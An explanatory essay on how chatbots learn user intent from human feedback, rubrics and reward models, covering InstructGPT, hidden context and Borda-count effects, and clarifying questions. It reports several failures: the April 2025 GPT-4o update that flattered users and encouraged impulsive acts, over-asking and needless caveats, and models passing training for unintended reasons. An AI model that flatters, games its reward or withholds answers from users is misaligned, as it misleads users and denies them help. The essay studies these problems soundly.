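(0.3 / 0.7) × exp(1/β)

The contractor's choice changes what the next shopper reads, and the effect is larger when the penalty is weaker. The chatbot writes A 41 per cent of the time with a strong penalty (β = 2) and 76 per cent of the time with a weaker one (β = 0.5).

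As a side effect, this stage made the models worse at some standard tasks, such as translating from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training.

### What InstructGPT showed about intent

Contractors preferred replies from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors chose InstructGPT's reply 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summaries, where the reply should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's replies contained made-up information in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

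The larger GPT-3 presumably had more knowledge than the small InstructGPT model, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why GPT-3 did worse. It hadn't learned to treat the prompt as a request. Feedback from a few dozen people taught the small model to do that.

Understanding intent involves more than recognising a request. OpenAI told the contractors to try to infer what the user wanted and to consider what the user would expect without mentioning it, such as a truthful answer. It also told them to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. Skipping these was sensible for collecting clean data, but a contractor might well have skipped a prompt that said only "cigarettes", so the models probably had few examples of how to handle such a query.

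In the main test, contractors judged whether the replies were helpful, rather than the customers who had written the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who reads only the prompt may mistake what its author meant. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, had much the same preferences as the first group. This makes it unlikely that the models had just picked up one team's tastes, but the new group also had to guess what the customers wanted. Early in the project, contractors also marked whether replies were potentially harmful. OpenAI dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the replies.

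InstructGPT still gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, and it could miss a false premise, the fault that Kaplan's program corrected in 1978.

### Rubrics as rewards

A preference comparison doesn't record the reason for a choice. The rater may have preferred reply A because it admitted that the shop had no cigarettes, or because it was politer. A rubric makes the reasons explicit, and developers now use rubrics like HealthBench's for training as well as testing. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward as a weighted sum:

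r(x, y) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Each s is the reply's score on one criterion, usually assigned by a judge model, and each w is that criterion's weight. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the chatbot write several replies to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

The four answers to the liver test question scored 20, −33, 67 and 100 per cent on the invented rubric, an average of 38. GRPO would make the answer that gives only figures less probable, even if the figures were accurate, because it omits the caveat about sex, age and laboratory. It would make both answers with the caveat more probable. This kind of feedback can therefore penalise an omission directly, if whoever wrote the rubric thought of it.

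*Autorubric* (2026) tested the approach on 402 prompts, each with an average of about seven expert-curated criteria. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters wrote the replies, and one of Google's Gemini models judged them for a total of about $12. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two. The gain is modest, and scores on training prompts are weak evidence of performance on new ones. The researchers chose the final model from ten checkpoints by its score on a separate set of 81 prompts, which somewhat inflates the result. The prompts tested complex written instructions, so the experiment is better evidence about stated requirements than about unstated ones.

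Rubrics written by experts are scarce, so researchers sometimes have models write rubrics instead. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI models to turn reference answers to medical and scientific questions into lists of 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. This is cheap, but if a reference answer gives only the men's range for a liver test, it provides no basis for a criterion that requires the women's range.

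Adding up points can also hide important differences. On the liver rubric, a reply that gives the range (3 points), asks for the user's details (5) and wrongly states that a normal result rules out liver disease (−8) scores zero, the same as a reply that meets no criterion. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a statistical method from exam scoring that accounts for how well each criterion separates good replies from bad ones. A small model trained this way scored an average of 1.7 points higher across four test sets than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

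A rubric can also teach a bad habit if it rewards a behaviour but never penalises its overuse. If every rubric gives points for asking about the user's circumstances, the chatbot may learn to ask everyone, even when the question needs no details. Paired prompts like those Li and colleagues used would help. For example, a reply could earn points for mentioning nicotine patches to a smoker who wants to stop, and lose points for pressing patches on a smoker who wants more cigarettes.

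### Models that judge by written principles

Writing a rubric for every prompt takes a lot of work, so developers can instead give a model a short list of general principles. They show it two replies to "cigarettes" along with a principle such as "respect the user's right to make her own decisions", ask which reply follows the principle better, and record the choice as a preference comparison. Developers can generate any number of comparisons from one page of principles, and they can revise the page without hiring new raters. But this model has no more information about the user than the chatbot does, so it can't determine whether she wants to quit.

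Anthropic and OpenAI have published long documents describing how their models should behave. When Anthropic announced *Claude's Constitution*, it said the document plays a "crucial role" in training its Claude models and that any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. OpenAI trains its models towards its Model Spec, and in March 2026 it released test scenarios that cover as much of the Spec as possible. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that its models have improved on these tests over time, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer policies. The scores reflect everything OpenAI did in training, so they can't isolate the effect of feedback from models.

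OpenAI also says its models still fall short of the Spec partly because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. The chatbot that always recommends driving would be an extreme case, since it would earn full reward on car-wash questions.

### Learning from what users write next

Users also give feedback when they reply. "No, I want to buy them" is more informative than a low rating because the user says what was wrong. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes an early method for learning from such comments. A person comments on a model's answer, and the model writes several revisions. The researchers use a scoring function to pick the revision that best incorporates the comment, then train the model to produce it from the original prompt.

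The method works only if the model can use a comment. In a test where models had to remove specified offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time and the smallest 1 per cent. The largest InstructGPT model scored 35.6 per cent, so training on human preferences had not clearly made it better at using feedback. Current models are much more capable. GPT-OSS, for example, revised its answers better with users' comments than without them.

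Training on such revisions works well when the comment points out a fault that would matter to anyone, such as a missing condition. It can go wrong when the comment reveals something about one user, because the training example keeps the original query and the revised answer but leaves out the comment. If the query was "cigarettes" and the comment was "I want to buy them", the model learns to answer the next person who types "cigarettes" as if they also wanted to buy them.

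Relying on complaints alone would make this worse. If the chatbot recommends nicotine patches, people who want to buy cigarettes object, and training on their objections moves it towards selling cigarettes. Then people who want to quit object, and training moves it back. To avoid this, developers also have to count satisfied users, most of whom probably write nothing. They would do better to conclude from both sets of objections that the query is ambiguous, and that a reply should cover both readings or ask which one the user meant.

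### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's guidance on helpfulness starts with the user's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should also consider the user's final goals. If it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out, since the user presumably wants the whole program to work. Joshi and colleagues' expert did much the same for the student who could no longer drop a course. Anthropic also includes standards that users might never think to mention, such as keeping to the programming language they are already using.

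Anthropic says Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Claude should care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and it can voice concerns about a decision but should respect the user's right to make it. Anthropic also worries that training Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional might teach it more generally to put covering itself ahead of the user's needs. A rule that every reply about cigarettes must mention quitting could plausibly have the same effect.

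OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition) relies more on explicit rules. It ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of developers who build products on its models, then users' requests. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed some swearing. OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at this lowest level, partly to avoid being paternalistic. The *Model Spec* also warns that an assistant could misread a user's underlying goal, for example by deleting all the files when asked to "clean up my desktop". It says the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask where appropriate.

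In one of OpenAI's examples, which is close to the cigarette search, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply opens with a warning that the industry is heavily regulated and then provides a plan. The rejected reply begins with ethical questions that the user should consider first. A founder needs to know about the regulation to carry out the plan, whereas the ethical questions are about whether he should have one. A chatbot that made the same distinction could tell a would-be buyer that the shop sells no cigarettes without lecturing her about smoking.

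Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly in method. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgement, because fixed rules fail in situations nobody anticipated. OpenAI argues that explicit defaults make behaviour more predictable and give the public something definite to criticise. Their advice on intent overlaps a good deal, and neither company's principles determine what a one-word query means.

Both also let the business that runs a chatbot restrict what it tells users. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that instructs Claude not to discuss the weather, perhaps so that customers don't take its remarks as a forecast of delays. Claude should comply, but it should tell customers who ask about the weather that it can't discuss the topic. They then know that something is missing and can look elsewhere.

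OpenAI has revised its Spec since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it clarified in August 2026 how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists a later update.

### Habits that feedback can teach and facts it cannot supply

Feedback can teach a chatbot what people usually mean. Demonstrations and comparisons teach it that a question calls for an answer, and that a user who mentions a deadline probably wants something short. They can also teach it to notice cues, such as signs of distress. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise these signs more accurately, with guidance from mental health experts. Format is even easier to teach, because raters can see it at a glance. A May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant was meant to produce fewer replies that were too long or full of bullet points.

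Caveats are harder to get right using user feedback. OpenAI said in March 2026 that GPT-5.3 Instant used fewer unnecessary caveats, and that the change reflected user feedback. Users easily notice a pointless warning, but they can't complain about a necessary one they never saw. A company that listened only to complaints would therefore tend to remove too many caveats. Expert rubrics like HealthBench's can counteract that tendency.

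None of this tells a chatbot whether the person now typing "cigarettes" wants to quit. OpenAI itself notes that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation". If two users send the same words with the same history and settings, the model receives the same x for both, so the best that training can do is to favour the reply with the highest average value:

average value of y = Σ P(u | x) × (value of y to user u)

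The sum runs over the kinds of user who might have sent x, and P(u | x) is the share of each kind. More feedback can improve the estimates of these shares and of what each kind of user values. In the earlier example, where 55 per cent wanted to buy and 45 per cent to quit, more feedback could move the chatbot from guessing "buy", worth 0.55, to covering both readings, worth 0.8. The chatbot still couldn't give every user exactly the right answer, because x doesn't contain the deciding fact.

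A question can bring that fact into x, but training has to reward the chatbot for asking it. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, each exercise ended after a single reply, so the reward model scored a clarifying question without the user's answer or the better reply that would have followed. In the cigarette example, if asking lowers the value to the user by 0.1, it is worth 0.9, more than any immediate reply. But if raters give a bare question 0.4 because it answers nothing, training will favour the reply that covers both readings. Developers can correct this by continuing the exercise for another turn and scoring the chatbot's final reply, though real users, or a simulation that behaves like them, then have to answer the chatbot's questions.

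## Context that human raters do not see

The right reply to "cigarettes" depends on a fact that is missing from the chatbot's input and usually from the rater's screen. One argument against training on human preferences is that raters judge replies without knowing the user's situation. They fill the gap with different assumptions, and training merges their judgements into one score for each reply. The chatbot therefore learns a compromise that may suit few of its users.

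In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use "hidden context" to mean information that affected a rater's judgement but is absent from the data the model learns from. It could be the rater's income, the instructions the rater was following, or the purpose the rater imagined the user had. In their invented example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in America, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The replies become slightly better for most customers and much worse for the students who need the money.

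### How much a rater misses

InstructGPT's contractors had only the prompt to go on, so the argument starts from a fair description of how raters work, but it leaves open how much their verdicts would change if they knew more. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money, modelled on Reddit posts. People who reported professional experience in health care or financial advice then described imaginary clients, some of them vulnerable because of debt, isolation or chronic illness. A judge rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

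The replies scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user. The same replies scored 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable clients but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the most vulnerable. For clients in between, health advice scored about a point lower than for a generic user, and financial advice scored almost the same.

Real users might mention some of these facts themselves, so in a second experiment the researchers added up to five facts about the client to each question and collected new replies. Some versions used the facts chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention, and others used those the professionals considered most relevant to safe advice. Neither set of facts closed the gap between the two ratings. Either the remaining risk depended on facts outside those five, or the chatbots were given the right facts and used them poorly.

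OpenAI's o3 model was the judge in both experiments, and Kempermann and colleagues did not check its ratings against those of human experts. The drop appeared for all three chatbots and both subjects, but because all the ratings came from one model, the direction of the drop is more trustworthy than its size.

### Why raters disagree

If raters fill the gap in different ways, they should often disagree about the same two replies. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two large collections of preference comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair. Raters disagreed on 39 per cent of all pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

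The researchers then read a sample of the disagreements and labelled the causes, often more than one per case. An underspecified task contributed to 20 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 22 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases. One prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a server for PostgreSQL, a database program. One reply introduced itself as a server in ordinary sentences, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Both replies are reasonable readings of the request. Reply length was a more common cause, at 38 and 44 per cent, and some disagreements involved errors in the replies.

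Multiplying these shares suggests that an underspecified task contributed to disagreement in about 8 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 5 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. Raters do therefore fill gaps differently, but this explains only a minority of their disagreements. Raters can also agree on an answer that lacks context. If they all assume that the normal range for men applies to everyone, they will all approve the same incomplete answer about liver tests.

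### What changes when raters get the context

A more direct test is to give raters the missing facts. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, had language models write follow-up questions for underspecified queries, along with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might be whether the user has high blood pressure, and the answer "yes" becomes part of the context. The study compared three pairs of chatbots, using 100 pairs of replies for each, and three people judged every pair of replies. The table shows their majority verdicts on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

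| Who had the context | Preferred GPT-4o | Preferred Gemini | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| Raters only | 41% | 51% | 9% |
| Raters and chatbots | 53% | 33% | 14% |

Giving context only to the human raters hardly changed the totals, although individual verdicts may have changed in both directions. GPT-4o overtook Gemini only when the chatbots also had the context and could write different replies. But with language models as judges, context raised GPT-4o's share of the verdicts from 39 to 54 per cent even though the replies were unchanged.

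Agreement between human raters rose by 3 to 9 percentage points when they had context, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant. Raters also cited surface features such as style and length less often as reasons for their verdicts. Real context could have a larger effect, because models invented the context used here, and the people who checked a sample considered only about 76 per cent of the follow-up questions important. Still, these results give little reason to think that raters would reverse most of their verdicts if they knew more about the user.

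### Why a divided vote can favour patches

When several people judge the same pair of replies, developers commonly train the reward model only on the majority's choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model this way on HelpSteer2, where raters score replies from 1 to 5. On average, the model scored the two replies 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the better one and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. When raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, the difference was 1.34. Training a chatbot on such scores favours one reply almost as strongly when raters are split as when they agree.

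Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how a reward model ranks replies when its data contains hidden context. Let p(a, b) be the share of raters who prefer reply a to reply b, and let n be the number of possible replies. The Borda count of reply a is its average share of wins:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a, b)

The sum runs over every reply b, and a reply counts as winning half the time against itself. By their theorem, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula scores a higher than b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way.

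The proof rests on what happens when training has reduced the error as far as possible. At that point, the wins that the scores predict for each reply must add up to its actual wins:

Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))) = Σ p(a, b)

Both sums run over the other replies. A reply with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so the reply with more actual wins must have the higher score. The theorem assumes a finite set of replies, unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any two replies, and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

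Suppose the chatbot could answer the query "cigarettes" with a list of shops that sell them, a recommendation of nicotine patches, or a history of tobacco. Suppose also that 55 per cent of the raters imagine a buyer and rank shops first, then patches, then history. The other 45 per cent imagine someone who wants to quit and rank patches first, then history, then shops.

| Comparison | Raters who chose the first reply | Reward model's prediction |
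|---|---|---|
| Shops against patches | 55% | 37% |
| Shops against history | 55% | 73% |
| Patches against history | 100% | 82% |

Shops beat each rival by 55 to 45, but their win rates add up to only 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. Patches total 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45 and history totals 0.45, so patches get the highest score. The best-fitting scores are 0.53 for patches, 0 for shops and −0.99 for history. From these, the reward model predicts that 63 per cent of raters prefer patches to shops, although only 45 per cent do. A chatbot trained hard on these scores will recommend patches to everyone who types "cigarettes".

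If the developers remove the history of tobacco from the comparisons, shops beat patches by 0.55 to 0.45, even though no rater has changed their mind about either and none had put history first. The order of two replies can therefore depend on which other replies the developers include.

Real comparisons don't meet all the theorem's conditions. Developers usually compare replies that the chatbot tends to write, so unusual replies are compared less often. In this example, shops regain first place if each comparison involving history is less than about 22 per cent as common as the one between shops and patches. A real reward model also can't score each reply independently, because learning from one prompt affects its scores on others. An and Du (2026) nevertheless treat the link between preference training and Borda count as established in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a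 review of machine learning and voting theory.

### Is the compromise a bad one?

One could argue for recommending patches, because every rater ranks them first or second, while 45 per cent rank shops last. Whether patches are the better reply depends on how much each group values them, which the comparisons don't record.

Suppose each rater's favourite reply is worth 1 and their last choice is worth 0. If patches, the middle choice for the 55% who want to buy cigarettes, are worth 0.5 to them, patches average 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.725, compared with 0.55 for shops. If patches are worth only 0.1 to them, the average falls to 0.505 and shops have the higher average. The raters make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, however many there are.

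They also identify conditions under which hidden context does no harm. If it acts like random noise that affects all replies in the same way, the Borda count normally ranks the replies by their average value. The ranking is more likely to be wrong when a reply matters far more to some people than to others. Suppose that 80 per cent of the college chatbot's customers are well off and each loses 1 point from reading about the Pell Grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grant gains customers 3.2 points on average, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20.

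Raters can also have a reason to misstate their preferences. If the raters who imagine a buyer falsely rank history above patches, the totals become 1.10 for shops, 1.00 for history and 0.90 for patches, so their favourite, shops, wins. Paid raters probably have little reason to do this, but a business whose products the chatbot might recommend would have more.

In a simulation, the researchers confirmed that the learned scores followed the Borda count and departed from average value. Each option had a number. Options numbered up to 0.8 were worth that number to everyone, while those above 0.8 were worth twice their number to half the raters and nothing to the rest. An option worth 0.7 to everyone therefore wins 80 per cent of its comparisons, while one worth 1.8 to half the raters and nothing to the others wins only 50 per cent, even though its average value is higher, at 0.9.

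### Clarifying questions and later turns

A rater who sees only the next reply can't tell what a clarifying question would lead to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that raters therefore prefer a complete answer that presumes one meaning to a question that doesn't yet answer anything. This would help explain why chatbots ask so few clarifying questions. However, the researchers call their suggestion speculation and did not test it on human raters.

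Some related evidence comes from language models used as judges. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a request for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplied code that also converted everything to lower case and deleted common words. The other first asked the user about such choices. A judge model rated the first reply more helpful, although its code was wrong for this user. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found cases in an existing test where the automatic judge unfairly marked down chatbots that asked for clarification.

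Zhang, Knox and Choi delayed the judgement until simulated users had answered the chatbot's question and seen its next reply. The users then judge whether they got the answer they wanted, and the score for asking is the share who did. With the earlier split between buyers and quitters, recommending shops satisfies 55 per cent of users, while asking a question satisfies all of them if the chatbot uses their answers well. If asking and answering tie, the direct answer is ranked higher, which discourages needless questions.

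The researchers tested the method on factual search queries, many of which had different right answers depending on how they were interpreted. They measured F1, which combines the share of expected answers a model found with the share of its answers that were right. A version of Llama 3 that always answered directly scored 24.8 out of 100, and one trained to ask a question first scored 31.5. After further training with an ordinary reward model, which had learned from judgements of single replies, the score was little changed at 30.9. When the further training used the outcome of the later turn instead, the score rose to 36.5. On two other models, the new method scored 4 to 5 points higher than training with the ordinary reward model.

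These gains come from asking better questions, since the models in that comparison asked one every time. Another version could choose between asking and answering. With Llama 2, its choices matched human labels of whether a query was ambiguous 53.7 per cent of the time, while random choices with the same share of direct answers would have matched 52.1 per cent. A second measure counted a direct answer as right only if the query was clear and the model would answer it correctly, and otherwise counted asking a question as right. By that standard, 61.9 per cent of the model's choices were right, compared with 55.4 per cent of random ones. Judging one turn further ahead therefore improved the model's questions more than its decisions about when to ask them.

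CollabLLM applies the same idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reply's reward is the average, over several such continuations, of

task success + engagement − length penalty

A language model rates engagement, and a penalty discourages conversations that take long to read. Training a small version of Llama 3.1 this way raised the share of programming tests passed from 9.3 to 13.0 per cent and accuracy on hard maths problems from 11.0 to 16.5 per cent. Instructing the original model to ask questions raised them less, to 11.0 and 12.5 per cent.

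Wu, Galley and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with help from one of these three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 per cent compared with the original model. This is better evidence than a stranger's rating, because the participants knew what they wanted to write and judged the finished document. But the study covered only writing tasks, and its conversations lasted at least eight turns, longer than most chatbot conversations.

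The training also made CollabLLM ask too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones but did not directly answer 28 per cent of the clear ones. GPT-4o's figures were 15 and 4 per cent. The gap between the two rates, one measure of selectivity, was 25 percentage points for CollabLLM and 11 for GPT-4o. But if fewer than about 38 per cent of the questions users put to a chatbot were ambiguous, GPT-4o would choose correctly between asking and answering more often. One participant in the writing study complained that the assistant had asked for information it already had.

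### What users' approval rewarded in GPT-4o

Users who rate replies in their own conversations don't have to guess the context, but an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model shows that this isn't enough. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

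The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It says users' feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably made the flattery worse. This was an early assessment, and the company reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. It also saw cases in which the chatbot's memory of a user increased the flattery.

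An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. If a chatbot tells a user that his plan to leave his job is brilliant, he may press thumbs-up at once. He knows his savings and his family situation, but he doesn't yet know how the plan will turn out, and the reward model has no information about that either. Patrick Wilson warned that library users' satisfaction can be illusory, and his warning applies equally here.

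This fault differs from the one in the vote over patches. If nearly every user prefers the flattering reply, it will win under any voting rule, and more ratings of the same kind will only make the result more certain. Someone has to judge the reply by another standard or at a later time.

Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users and later said this was "the wrong call".

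### Passing the context on

Giving raters facts about the user can backfire if the reward model doesn't get the same facts. Suppose raters rank three replies, which are a list of shops, a recommendation of patches and a reply that covers both. The developers tell 55 per cent of the raters that the user wants to buy cigarettes and the rest that the user wants to quit. The first group ranks the shops first and the patches last, the second group does the reverse, and both groups put the reply that covers both in second place. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, the average scores are 1.10 for shops, 1.00 for the reply that covers both and 0.90 for patches.

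A reward model that sees only "cigarettes" will therefore rank shops first, even though that guess is worth 0.55 in the earlier example and a reply covering both possibilities is worth 0.8. The developers created this hidden context by telling the raters the purpose of the query. Raters who didn't know the purpose but kept both possibilities in mind would have chosen the better reply.

If the data includes the user's purpose, the reward model can learn to favour shops for buyers and patches for people who want to quit. The chatbot can then apply this preference when the conversation reveals the purpose. When it doesn't, raters should judge replies with the same uncertainty as the chatbot. Detailed profiles like those used by Kempermann and colleagues are still useful for testing, because they show which users a reply would harm, even if the chatbot couldn't have known.

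### Keeping a record of disagreement

A reward model can also predict a range of scores for each reply, wide if raters are likely to be divided and narrow if they are likely to agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a collection of comparisons from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest reply, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The criterion each rater used is hidden context, because an ordinary reward model is trained on the whole collection without that information.

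The researchers scored pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The ordinary reward model gave the harmful reply the higher score in 25 per cent of cases. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so in under 4 per cent, but it was no better than chance at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts.

Predicting a range didn't help when the researchers compared only the average scores. When they compared the low end of each range, the better of their two versions preferred the harmful reply in 13 per cent of cases. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2. The researchers tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot on the new scores to see whether it became safer.

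Zhang, Wang and colleagues built reward models on a similar principle and tested how well they could distinguish cases where raters disagreed from cases where they agreed. The probability that a model rated a randomly chosen case of disagreement as more divisive than one of agreement was 0.16 higher than for standard reward models. If a model flagged "cigarettes" as divisive, the chatbot could ask the user a question. A cautious rule would also favour the reply that covers both readings, because it is worth 0.8 to everyone, while the other two are worth 1 to some users and 0 to the rest.

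The same caution would hurt the students who need the Pell Grant. A reply that mentions the grant scores 1 point lower for most customers, so the low end of its range is below that of a reply that leaves the grant out. The cautious rule therefore drops the grant, even though mentioning it greatly raises the average score. Developers can use a wide range to see where people's interests conflict, but they still have to decide whose interests should count for more. An and Du call combining differing preferences one of the field's open problems.

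### Asking the people affected

Developers could ask low-income students directly about the college chatbot, but if these students joined the pool of raters in proportion to their numbers, the other raters would outvote them 80 to 20. Their judgements make a difference only if the company reports them separately or gives them more weight. Kempermann and colleagues found the drop in safety for the most vulnerable clients by reporting results separately, whereas an average over all clients would have partly concealed it.

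Experts can notice dangers that users miss, as HealthBench's doctors did when they listed specific mistakes to avoid. But their advice has limits. In the *Safe for Whom?* study, the facts that professionals ranked as most relevant did not make the chatbots' replies safe enough to close the gap. A company can also overrule its experts, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also planned a trial phase in which users could volunteer feedback. Volunteers can describe their own circumstances better than any rater can, but people who are isolated, ill or unsure with technology, the groups that the professionals counted as more vulnerable, may be the least likely to sign up.
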